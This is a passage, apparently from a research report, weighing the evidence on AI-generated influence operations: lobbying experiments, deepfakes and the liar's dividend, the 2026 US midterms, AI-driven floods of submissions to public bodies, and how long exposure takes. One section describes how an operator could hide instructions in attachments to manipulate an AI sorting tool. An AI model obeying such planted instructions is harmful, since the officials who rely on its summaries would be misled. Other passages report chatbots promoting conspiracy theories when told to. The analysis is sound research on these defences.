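None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The veterans' advocate is the strongest test, because they had strong relationships in the legislature and met 22 of the 24 assigned legislators face to face. Among legislators who got the same information from a nonpartisan staffer, support was more than 10 points higher than in the control group. Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the staffer having received more of the popular bills by chance. The remaining 4-point difference has a margin of error from about −2 to +10, so it could be due to chance. But an earlier experiment with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more likely.

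Lobbying may work better at other times and in other places. The bills in these experiments were already written, and lobbyists may have more influence on which bills come up and what the first drafts contain. Camp and colleagues cite two other field experiments. In one, calls from an interest group's staff had no effect, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded legislators. In the other, lobbying legislators' aides raised support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner instead of meeting at the capitol.

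Studies of actual votes in Congress also find small effects. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates that lobbying modestly influences roll-call votes, and finds that conservative groups tend to lobby legislators whose districts are already conservative. It infers who lobbied whom from campaign donations, which are an imperfect guide to private meetings.

Legislators pay more attention to each other. Political scientists call it cue-taking when a legislator follows the position of a trusted colleague who knows the subject better. Cue-taking is hard to measure because like-minded people become friends and would often vote alike anyway. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer addressed this with two experiments that provided information to randomly chosen members of a state legislature, then checked whether the effect spread to the colleagues they normally talked with. Because the recipients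 were chosen at random, friendship between like-minded people could not explain the spread.

Zelizer found that cue-taking influenced a large share of legislators' positions, mostly late in the process, and tended to supplement rather than replace what they learned from other expert sources. Zelizer (2019) writes in a plain-language summary, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, that changing one person's mind "can lead others to follow". The Niskanen Center describes similar evidence from Congress by Christian Fong. When a member joins a new committee partway through a term, that member's usual cosponsors start voting with the member more often on the committee's subject.

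### Mass mail or a trusted intermediary

These results suggest that an operator could gain more by deceiving one trusted person than by sending thousands of letters. Suppose a board splits 7 to 5, as in Los Angeles, and an operator needs two members to change sides. With a mass mailing, the operator has to persuade both. But if one usually defers to the other's expertise on technical questions, the operator needs to convince only the more expert member, or the staffer who briefs that member. The second member would then hear the false claim from a colleague who believed it.

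Getting that far is difficult, however. The advocate for veterans was a real person with real contacts, and still had no measurable effect. A persona that passes as a friendly lobbyist may do no better, and it cannot meet aides in person. The staffer's apparent advantage came from a nonpartisan job inside the legislature, which an outsider cannot claim to have. An operator would have to deceive the staffer first and hope that the false information survived any checks. The experiments used honest information, so they cannot show how often that would happen.

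Companies already lobby through public officials without using AI or invented people. SEJ's *Gas Giants Ghostwrote Letters Of Support From Elected Officials* says HuffPost obtained emails showing that lobbyists and consultants for Williams and another pipeline company drafted letters that local officials in North Carolina and Virginia then sent to federal regulators. The officials knew what they were signing, but a regulator reading the letters could easily have mistaken the companies' words for the independent judgement of several elected leaders.

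Deception through an intermediary would also be harder to discover than the campaign in Forsyth County, where the commissioners had more than a thousand messages they could check and needed to answer only a few to learn that something was wrong.

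## Whether fabricated material measurably raises distrust and polarisation

If abundant fabrication does damage even when few people believe the fakes, researchers should be able to detect some of that damage. People would trust accurate news less, politicians could escape scandals by calling true reports fake, and supporters of rival parties would dislike each other more. Experiments provide good evidence for the effect on scandals, at least when the scandal is reported in writing, but the evidence for the other two effects is more mixed. Nearly all of the experiments tested members of the public rather than officials.

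### Trust in genuine news

*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports one of the first experiments on whether deepfakes lower trust. It used a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed had made in 2018 to teach people about the technology. Each person in a large, representative British sample watched one of three cuts, two of which left out the part revealing that the video was fake. About half the participants were not fooled, roughly one in six believed the video, and a third were unsure. Those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media.

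The last step, from uncertainty to lower trust, is the weakest. Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned which cut of the video each person saw, but they could not randomly assign who felt unsure. People who already distrusted social media may have been quicker to doubt the video. Lower trust in social media posts is also not obviously harmful, since sceptics would call it sensible adaptation. The Washington Post ran the researchers' own summary under the headline *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. Chadwick (2020) objected that editors had changed the headline and that it somewhat misrepresented the findings. In the summary, Vaccari and Chadwick warned of a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust to cynicism, and cynicism to carelessness about what people share, but a single experiment with one video could not test that sequence.

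Warnings about fakes can lower trust too. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones.

How much that matters depends on how common falsehoods are. As an invented example, suppose someone reads 98 accurate reports and 2 false ones a month, and a warning makes them 5 percentage points less likely to believe each report. On average, the warning would prevent 0.1 false beliefs and 4.9 true ones a month. If half of the reports were false, it would prevent equal numbers of each. A public campaign about deepfakes could therefore do more harm than good while deepfakes are rare, unless it also helps people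 tell real from fake.

People who say they trust the news less may not use it less. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell AI-made images from real ones. Those readers then reported about 0.1 standard deviations less trust in news, including in the newspaper itself. But they visited its website 2.5% more often immediately afterwards, and five months later 1.1% more of them were still subscribers. They seem to have decided that a source that checks its pictures is worth more when fakes are common. The participants already read a respected newspaper, however, and people who don't may respond by reading less news.

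Repeated surveys don't show a general collapse in trust in news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 40% of people across 48 countries and territories said they trusted most news most of the time. The share was the same in the two previous years, even as chatbots and image generators spread around the world. Trust has fallen in the United States, but most of the decline came before ChatGPT. The share of Americans who told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio had fallen from 68% to 32% by 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release. It reached 28% in 2025, the lowest since Gallup began asking in 1972.

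Neither series can isolate the effect of AI. Wars, elections, newsroom cuts and politicians' attacks on the press all affected trust in the same years, and there is no comparable country without AI to measure against. A flat average could also hide two opposite effects, for example if fakes make some people give up on news while others turn to outlets they know. The global figures count against the claim that trust is falling quickly everywhere, whatever the cause.

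### Politicians who call true reports fake

The liar's dividend is easier to test because a researcher can vary only the denial. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five such experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Participants read a transcript or watched the video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or gave one of two false denials written by the researchers. One denial stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents and invited supporters to rally round. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one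 measure.

| Denial | Change in support after a written report | Change in support after a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.17 standard deviations | No detectable change in either experiment |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.21 standard deviations | No detectable change in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |

The gains after written reports are substantial for a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the transcript without a denial said they would not support the politician. With either denial, the share was 32% to 34%. Schiff and colleagues had expected the attack on opponents to work mainly on the politician's own side. The gain was largest there, at 0.28 standard deviations, but supporters of the other party also moved by 0.17.

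In three of four tests, the politician's false denial failed when the evidence was a video. People probably find video harder to dismiss, although the wording of the denial may also have contributed, because claiming that somebody made a deepfake is bolder than saying that a written story is false. The exception came just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. More participants also knew about deepfakes by then. In early 2021, 22% had never heard of them, compared with 8% in late 2022.

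All of this happened before convincing AI video became widely available, so the results for video are the most likely to be out of date. If people resisted the denials because they thought video was hard to fake, that resistance should weaken as they learn otherwise. An updated version of the experiment would directly test Chesney and Citron's prediction that the liar's dividend grows with public awareness.

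It is less clear that the liar's dividend depends on fakes being common. In another of the experiments, a politician who claimed misinformation gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than one who apologised. The claim also gained 0.06 more than a plain "I didn't say it", but that difference could be due to chance. Politicians have always been able to deny things, and claiming misinformation may add little to a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues note that fakes might have made plain denials more effective too, but their experiment could not test this. In separate work, they found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain from claiming misinformation.

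The experiments also measured whether people believed the denial. In the last experiment, which had the clearest question, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions mostly found no change. Some people may have kept supporting a politician they thought was lying, perhaps because they liked seeing someone fight back.

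Trust in the media was no lower after the politician claimed misinformation than when the politician stayed silent. That counts against the idea that each false denial also damages the press, but trust had limited room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of people who saw no denial trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, probably because an apology confirms that the journalists were right.

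The difference between text and video matters for officials because much of the evidence they handle is written. A leaked memo about a falsified safety test, for example, is the kind of evidence that denials worked best against. But a regulator who receives such a memo, unlike a survey participant, can demand the original file or question the person who wrote it. No experiment has tested whether officials with those powers still give liars the benefit of the doubt.

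### Dislike of the other side

Affective polarisation usually concerns people's feelings rather than their beliefs. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, run for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and software moved those posts up for some people and down for others. Seeing more of them made people feel more than 2 points colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel more than 2 points warmer. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

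Two points out of 100 is a small change, but it took only ten days and involved posts already in circulation. The experiment shows that seeing hostile political posts can cause dislike, which surveys alone cannot establish. It did not separate true posts from false ones or human posts from AI-made ones, so it doesn't show that fabricated posts do more damage than a politician's real insults.

Changing people's feeds doesn't always have an effect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut by about a third what 23,377 users saw from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics during the 2020 election campaign. This did not measurably change how the users felt about the other side. The two results are compatible if the tone of a post matters more than who shares it. An operator who wanted to divide people would then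 do better to spread anger than to separate them into different audiences, as Chesney and Citron imagined in their example of two fake videos about the police.

AI can also make political arguments less hostile. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase their messages. The other person reported a better conversation and more respect for opposing views, though positions on gun control did not change. This worked because both people had agreed to talk and the assistant was designed to help.

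### When AI corrects false beliefs

The best-known evidence that AI can make people better informed is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's theory and evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought that facts could not change such beliefs because the beliefs met psychological needs.

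Chatbots can also persuade people with false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. The model was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies more favourably than the one that argued against them. But a second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. The effect of chatbots on public belief therefore depends largely on who instructs them.

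Ordinary chatbots mostly gave accurate answers before the 2026 US midterm elections. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, asked six chatbots about conspiracy theories, they rejected the theories, a result that *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) calls promising. A separate audit found that answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. But *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the Brennan Center's six chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asked one of them whether a video was real could become more confident without being better informed.

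Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Such low use limits both the good and the harm chatbots could have done.

### The 2026 US midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since AI video became cheap and convincing. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-made advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 campaign (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). Experts told Axios in September that voters might both fall for fakes and start doubting what was real (Walker, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, 2026).

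Most of the advertisements came from American campaigns, while foreign operators worked covertly. In early September the Bot Blocker project, which tracks pro-Russian accounts, warned about videos in which AI-made versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher told people not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026) reports that the project attributed the videos to a Russian bot network called Matryoshka, which posted clips on X under the logos of real news outlets.

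Bloomberg found that fake engagement had inflated the clips' view counts. Some clips reached 200,000 views in an hour and then gained no more, and almost nobody liked or reposted them. A journalist or a candidate's aide who looked only at the view count could easily have thought the videos were spreading.

A second Russian operation, Doppelgänger, tried to persuade Americans that Democrats had turned against Israel. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, describes more than 50 fake accounts posing as Israeli and French people. Over 1,000 other fake accounts shared their posts an estimated 150,000 times in three days. By 10 October, X had suspended so many of the accounts that only about 38,000 of the shares were still visible. Alethea found little genuine engagement with any single post. Many of the shares were placed in replies to politicians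 and news outlets, where an official checking public reaction might see them. There is no evidence that any official mistook them for real opinion.

Other videos misused the names and photographs of real people to attack two Democratic candidates for the Senate, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). One target was James Talarico, whom a fake video accused of sexual assault.

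Researchers at Alethea, Graphika and Clemson University attributed particular operations to Russia by comparing accounts, websites and methods, and outsiders can examine much of that work. The claim that American intelligence agencies had reached a similar conclusion rests on statements by Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who had read a classified report. Both are Democrats on their chambers' intelligence committees, and the campaign mainly attacked their party. They said the report described Moscow opposing supporters of Ukraine in both parties and using AI to undermine trust in candidates and the election. The public cannot check this, and their published remarks do not link the report to the celebrity videos specifically.

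Himes also distinguished influence from interference. He told reporters there was a "pretty robust influence environment" but no sign that foreign countries could tamper with the voting itself, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Finding no such interference does not show whether voters changed their minds.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and outperformed the polls, so the operations failed to stop them. Talarico also won, although Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the result, but quoted experts who thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lower trust.

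An election result can't show how large the effect was. If the fakes took 0.3 percentage points from a candidate who won by 4, nobody could detect the loss in the result, and the polls were off by more than that. The result makes a large effect against Democrats unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about turnout or anger. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, told NPR that posts in the last weeks were meant less to change opinions than to provoke anger or fear and so influence who voted.

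Open Measures' *After the Vote* provides the best information about trust after the election. Its researchers monitored social media in the weeks around the election and saw thousands of accounts claim that power cuts and faulty machines at polling stations were deliberate. These rumours didn't need AI, because the faults were real and only the explanation was false. The rumours faded considerably after President Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. Trump later posted doubts about voting machines, but those posts did not spread widely or lead to street protests.

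The timing suggests that one statement from a trusted leader reduced suspicion more than thousands of posts had raised it, though the clear result may also have helped. However, Open Measures tracked posts and protests rather than beliefs, and people can stop posting about fraud while still believing it happened. It also reported that the defeat deepened existing rifts among conservatives, but the election itself is enough to explain that.

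A fuller official account may take a long time. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the intelligence agencies finished a classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025. The public learned its main finding only in September 2026, from anonymous sources. The government has since reduced its work against foreign disinformation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, so it may also have less evidence to assess.

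### Why slow harm is hard to detect

Suppose AI fakes lower the share of people who trust the news by half a percentage point a year. A survey of 2,000 people, about the size of the Reuters Institute's national samples, has a margin of error of roughly 2 points. The margin for the difference between two such surveys is about 3 points, so the fall would take about six years to exceed it. By then the country would have had at least one national election and probably a change of government, so nobody could say how much of the fall was due to AI.

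Experiments can establish whether fabricated material causes distrust, but they usually measure the effect of one exposure over a few minutes. If each fake lowers trust by 0.01 standard deviations and the effects add up, a hundred fakes would lower it by a full standard deviation, a very large change, but if each effect fades before the next fake arrives, the total stays close to zero. To reliably detect a single effect that small, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group, more than ten times as many as Schiff and colleagues had in all five of their experiments combined. They call for research on repeated exposure for this reason.

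A null result rules out effects above a certain size, but only for the people, outcome and amount of exposure studied. The finding that one false denial did not lower trust in the media is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but very little evidence about the effect of ten years of denials. A slow effect is possible, but that is not evidence that one exists. The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that small effects add up, because people who gave the secretly persuasive chatbot more chances to argue were no more persuaded.

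Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring something that changes faster. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, study how operations change the prominence of ideas. In their later work on the false stories about President Zelenskyy, which they discuss in Jackson and Hendrix, they measured prominence by counting posts that contained words particular to each story. This method can't measure distrust, which has no particular words to search for. It would also miss some of Doppelgänger's activity, because its accounts shared posts without adding any text.

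Measuring a loss of trust among officials would be harder still. The 2016 survey of senior congressional aides received 101 replies. Two surveys of that size could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 14 percentage points in the share of aides who trust what constituents send them. Mail from real constituents could therefore lose much of its influence in Congress before such surveys detected the loss.

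## Whether institutions that must read everything can cope

Courts, planning authorities, scientific journals and regulators that invite public comments can ignore what they receive less freely than an aide can ignore a stranger's email, because law or custom obliges them to consider it. The Guardian (2026) reported that the British information regulator warns public bodies that they must answer freedom of information requests even if a chatbot seems to have drafted them and they contain mistakes. Planners must read every response to a consultation, some over 100 pages long, and represent them all fairly in one report, according to the University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*.

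Such duties were manageable while writing took effort. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that governments rely on difficult procedures to limit how many people use them, and that the difficulty is often deliberate. Language models remove most of the work of writing but much less of the work of checking. A malicious operator or a thousand well-meaning people can therefore take up an office's time with almost no effort.

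### A backlog in numbers

Suppose an office can handle 200 messages a day. It can keep up with 150, but at 300 its backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 6,000 after 60 working days. If staff read messages in order of arrival, a new one then waits 30 working days, by which time the vote it concerns may be over. Longer messages have the same effect, since 150 messages that take twice as long to check are as much work as 300.

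Suppose that 210 of the 300 daily messages are genuine, including 60 that the senders would not have written without AI, and that the other 90 are fabricated. The table shows what would happen if the office had adopted each response on the first day.

| Response | Assumed effect | Unread after 60 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 messages arrive and staff handle 200 | 6,000 | Long delays for everyone |
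| More staff | Two new employees handle 50 messages each | 0 | Two more salaries |
| AI sorting | Each message takes staff half as long | 0 | If the software misfiles 2% of genuine messages, staff miss about 250 |
| Identity checks | 90% of fabricated messages and 10% of genuine ones never arrive, leaving 198 | 0 | The office loses 1,260 genuine messages |
| Cap per sender | Frequent writers using their own names send 40 fewer messages, leaving 260 | 3,600 | The cap misses fabricated messages that each use a new name |
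| Ignoring volume | Software merges 120 messages that repeat an argument, leaving 180 | 0 | A real campaign by 100 people counts as one argument |

Even without any fabricated messages, this office would fall behind by 10 a day. If it waited 60 days to introduce identity checks, it would then have spare capacity for only two old messages a day and would need 3,000 working days to clear the backlog.

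### Surges that officials blame on AI

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for services under strain. They found 84 cases in which officials or a credible outside source blamed AI for a surge in requests. In 87% of them, people used language models to write text with little effort. More advanced uses, such as AI agents navigating government websites by themselves, were not yet evident. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, so limiting the number of requests would leave much of the problem unsolved.

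The collection can't show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed, because it includes only cases that somebody had already attributed to AI. TechCrunch (2026) reported that demand in most of the 84 cases was roughly flat until 2022 and then rose. But only 25 cases have figures over time, and demand for some services began rising before ChatGPT's release. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints. The figures showed a broad rise over three years, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

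Schmitz and colleagues count Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, among the more severe cases. Some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants now challenge refusals more often because doing so is easy, and no evidence shows that their success rate has increased. But if the rate has stayed the same, 55% more people are winning, and many of them would previously have accepted a wrong decision.

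British employment tribunals received 28% more claims from individuals between April and June than a year earlier, according to The Guardian, and had 70,000 such claims open at the end of June. Those figures do not show how many claimants used AI. The tribunals also completed fewer cases that quarter, which would have lengthened the queue even without the extra claims.

Legislators' offices are under similar pressure. A senior caseworker for a Labour member of parliament told The Guardian that AI plays some part in half of the emails the office receives, up from very few in 2024, and that these emails take longer to deal with. The Guardian also reported that, according to the GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, caseloads in some offices have at least doubled. These estimates come from people with good reason to want a lighter workload, and many of the emails probably come from real constituents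 with real problems. Even so, the emails make deception easier, because staff who are weeks behind have less time to phone the supposed sender of a suspicious letter.

### Objections to new buildings in Britain

PAS's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* reports that English councils say they are receiving more AI-generated comments on planning applications. Some come from residents who paid for help. Briefly's *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt, experts warn* describes Objector, a service that scans an application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes letters, speeches and videos aimed at councillors. Two Kent residents built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a building into a mosque. They charge £45 a time and say the service is for people who cannot afford a specialist.

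Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* reports that a single resident sent more than 500 emails, all apparently AI-generated, against one housing application in the Midlands. They included an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. At two minutes a page, reading the critique would take more than five hours. Peters reports in The MJ, a local government magazine, that an AI-driven campaign in Manchester produced at least 1,588 objections to one application. That number does not show how many people were behind the campaign or whether they had agreed to take part.

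In at least one case, the objections were forged. The Developer's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* reports that the planning lawyer Philip Kolvin ran them through an AI detector, and police then traced them to one person through internet addresses. The court gave that person a 12-month conditional discharge and ordered them to pay £111. Police were looking into two more cases.

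Forged letters can be hard to tell from honest ones written with AI, because honest people sometimes submit invented facts without knowing it. Aardvark Planning Law, a British firm, has seen AI-written objections that cited cases and appeal decisions that did not exist, according to Briefly. A resident could easily send such an objection in good faith, but council staff would still have to look up every citation.

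Planning officers should weigh the grounds for an objection rather than count the letters, so 1,588 objections that make the same point should carry no more weight than one. Staff still have to read them all in case one raises something new. Councils were already short of time. *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays* (Eichler, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% of respondents considered planning authorities' limited resources the main cause of delays.

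### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards. Fabricated papers like those linked to the Burke Institute operation would have to get past them to appear there.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that arXiv would limit each person to two submissions per calendar month from 1 October 2026, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had grown from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

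The increase of about 4% does not prove that the cap failed, because submissions had already been growing by nearly 3% a month on average and nobody knows how many would have arrived in October without the cap. The total is also a poor measure of success, and moderators' hours would be a better one. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that relatively few authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks (quoted in Gault 2026). If those authors now send fewer papers, moderators' workload could fall even as the total rises.

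Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap punishes the wrong people. It counts each paper only against the person who submits it, so a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent research, can avoid it by rotating submitters. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to split the submissions between colleagues or wait. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. Avasthi would rather have software check whether a paper's claims match its data and code, and let well-documented work through quickly. Avasthi says that Claude organised the first draft of the post from a list of grievances and ideas.

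arXiv also has a rule aimed more directly at fabrication. Authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, CERN Courier (2026) reports. This leaves careful users of AI alone, but moderators have to find the offenders. ChatAI cites a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share containing fabricated references rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. At the later rate, someone would have to check the references of 277 papers, on average, to find one offender. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

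### What the defences cost

Identity checks work best against forged names. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that Southern California's air quality agency, which could not establish who had sent it 20,000 emails, is considering human verification for every submission. That would not prove that the sender is the person named on the email. Asking for a postcode is easy, but a forger can look one up. An official digital identity is much harder to fake, but some people don't have one, and others will not give personal details to an agency that might leak them. A worker who wants to report an employer's pollution has particular reason to stay silent. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously, which helps only if they trust the agency to keep their identities separate from their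 comments.

AI sorting saves the most time. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the British government's trial of a tool for planning consultations cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, and that trials with five more authorities produced gains of around 90%. These figures measure only speed, so a tool could omit the only warning about flooding from its summary and still achieve them. Human readers make mistakes too. The University of Liverpool, which helped develop such a tool, notes that planners may give more weight to whatever they read last.

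A sorting tool determines which of several thousand comments an official hears about, so it becomes part of the official's circle and a target worth manipulating. An operator could hide instructions to the software in a long attachment, or reword one complaint so that it registers as several separate concerns. An operator with access to a similar tool could test submissions on it first, as Dogra and colleagues' AI lobbyist did with its critic. eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* reports that analysts predict an "AI arms race" in planning, but that prediction is not evidence that anyone has manipulated these tools.

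Reading a random sample by hand would provide some protection. In the illustration, staff who read 15 of the 300 daily messages would find about one misfiled genuine message a week. That is enough to detect a tool that is generally error-prone, but not one that an operator has manipulated into making errors on messages about a single decision.

Ignoring how many comments arrive removes the reward for sending thousands of copies. Schmitz and colleagues report that authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed consultation responses in batches, and that Japan has also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. But the number of letters used to be informative. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, points out that commenting took some effort, which helped officials see what mattered to people. An official who disregards the count cannot tell whether a whole town is furious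 about a hospital closing or one resident has used a chatbot to write all the letters. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club fears that new safeguards will also discourage people from taking part.

Some American agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a filter would also reject comments from real residents who used a chatbot to fix their grammar.

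### People who could not make themselves heard before

Writing to the authorities used to take more effort, which kept out frivolous messages but also people who work nights, write poor English or do not know which rule applies to them. Companies could hire someone to write for them. TechCrunch reports that some of the new claims come from people with a legitimate case who use AI to make it. An office that makes writing to it hard again may get its workload under control by shutting those people out again. Schmitz and colleagues note that fees and in-person appointments deter poorer and less digitally literate people most, and may not deter a determined attacker at all.

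The benefit shrinks if everybody uses AI, because officials have limited time and each letter gets less of it. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) therefore recommends turning private gains into collective ones. For example, if 400 tenants ask a council for the same inspection records, the council could publish the records once instead of answering each request.

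Schmitz and colleagues consider the effects so far moderate and do not expect governments to be overwhelmed, because fees and limits have contained earlier surges. They did not measure whether the recent responses worked. They would prefer governments to redesign services before a surge arrives. Large projects can take years, but smaller changes are quicker. For example, a form could ask for the decision in dispute, the reason for disputing it and one supporting document. A chatbot can fill in this form as easily as it can write a letter, but an official can read the form in a minute.

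## Whether laws, platforms and AI companies keep pace

An office can redesign its own forms, but it usually can't find out who runs a fake institute or punish whoever forged its mail. It relies on legislators, investigators and technology companies for that, and they often learn of an operation months after it began.

### How long exposure takes

The clearest dates come from five operations that were active in 2025, two of which have not come up so far. Graphika found 11 websites that published AI-written summaries of Chinese state television without disclosing it, and a French government agency later identified 13, according to Domino Theory. The security company Recorded Future tracks a Russian network it calls CopyCop. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) described hundreds of the network's fake news sites.

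| Operation | Start | Public exposure | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails against Southern California's gas appliance rules | Before the vote on 6 June 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 8 months after the vote | Two state laws, signed in July and September 2026 |
| International Burke Institute | Website registered in February 2025, first content in October | 25 August 2026 | 18 months after registration, about 10 after the first content | OpenAI and Meta acted against accounts; the website stayed online |
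| French advertising agency's fake news sites | Mid-2025 | September 2026 | More than a year | Anthropic banned the agency |
| Chinese state television's fake news sites | Mostly January to March 2025 | August 2025 | 4 to 8 months | Some sites stayed active |
| 35 CopyCop sites aimed at Americans | 29 January 2025 | 17 September 2025 | Nearly 8 months | Recorded Future published the addresses |

The delay in California matters most because the board had already voted by the time the Los Angeles Times traced the emails, eight months after the meeting. The meeting date comes from Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. Eight months was still much faster than the response to the fake net neutrality comments of 2017, which New York's attorney general did not report on until 2021.

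The length of the Burke Institute's delay depends on the starting date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked archived copies of the website and found nothing published before October 2025, so an investigator would have had little to notice in the first eight months.

The French network shows that a warning sign can appear long before the public hears of an operation. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 websites posing as local newsrooms. The agency published the articles under invented journalists' names and sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts promoted the articles. The sites published 318 articles about the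 Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly favourable to its government, but Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were.

On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a sign that they were connected. Anthropic doesn't give the date of its ban, but its report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban probably came at least 11 weeks after those articles. The public learned about the network a year after they appeared. The delay may have done little harm, since hardly any real readers responded to the articles.

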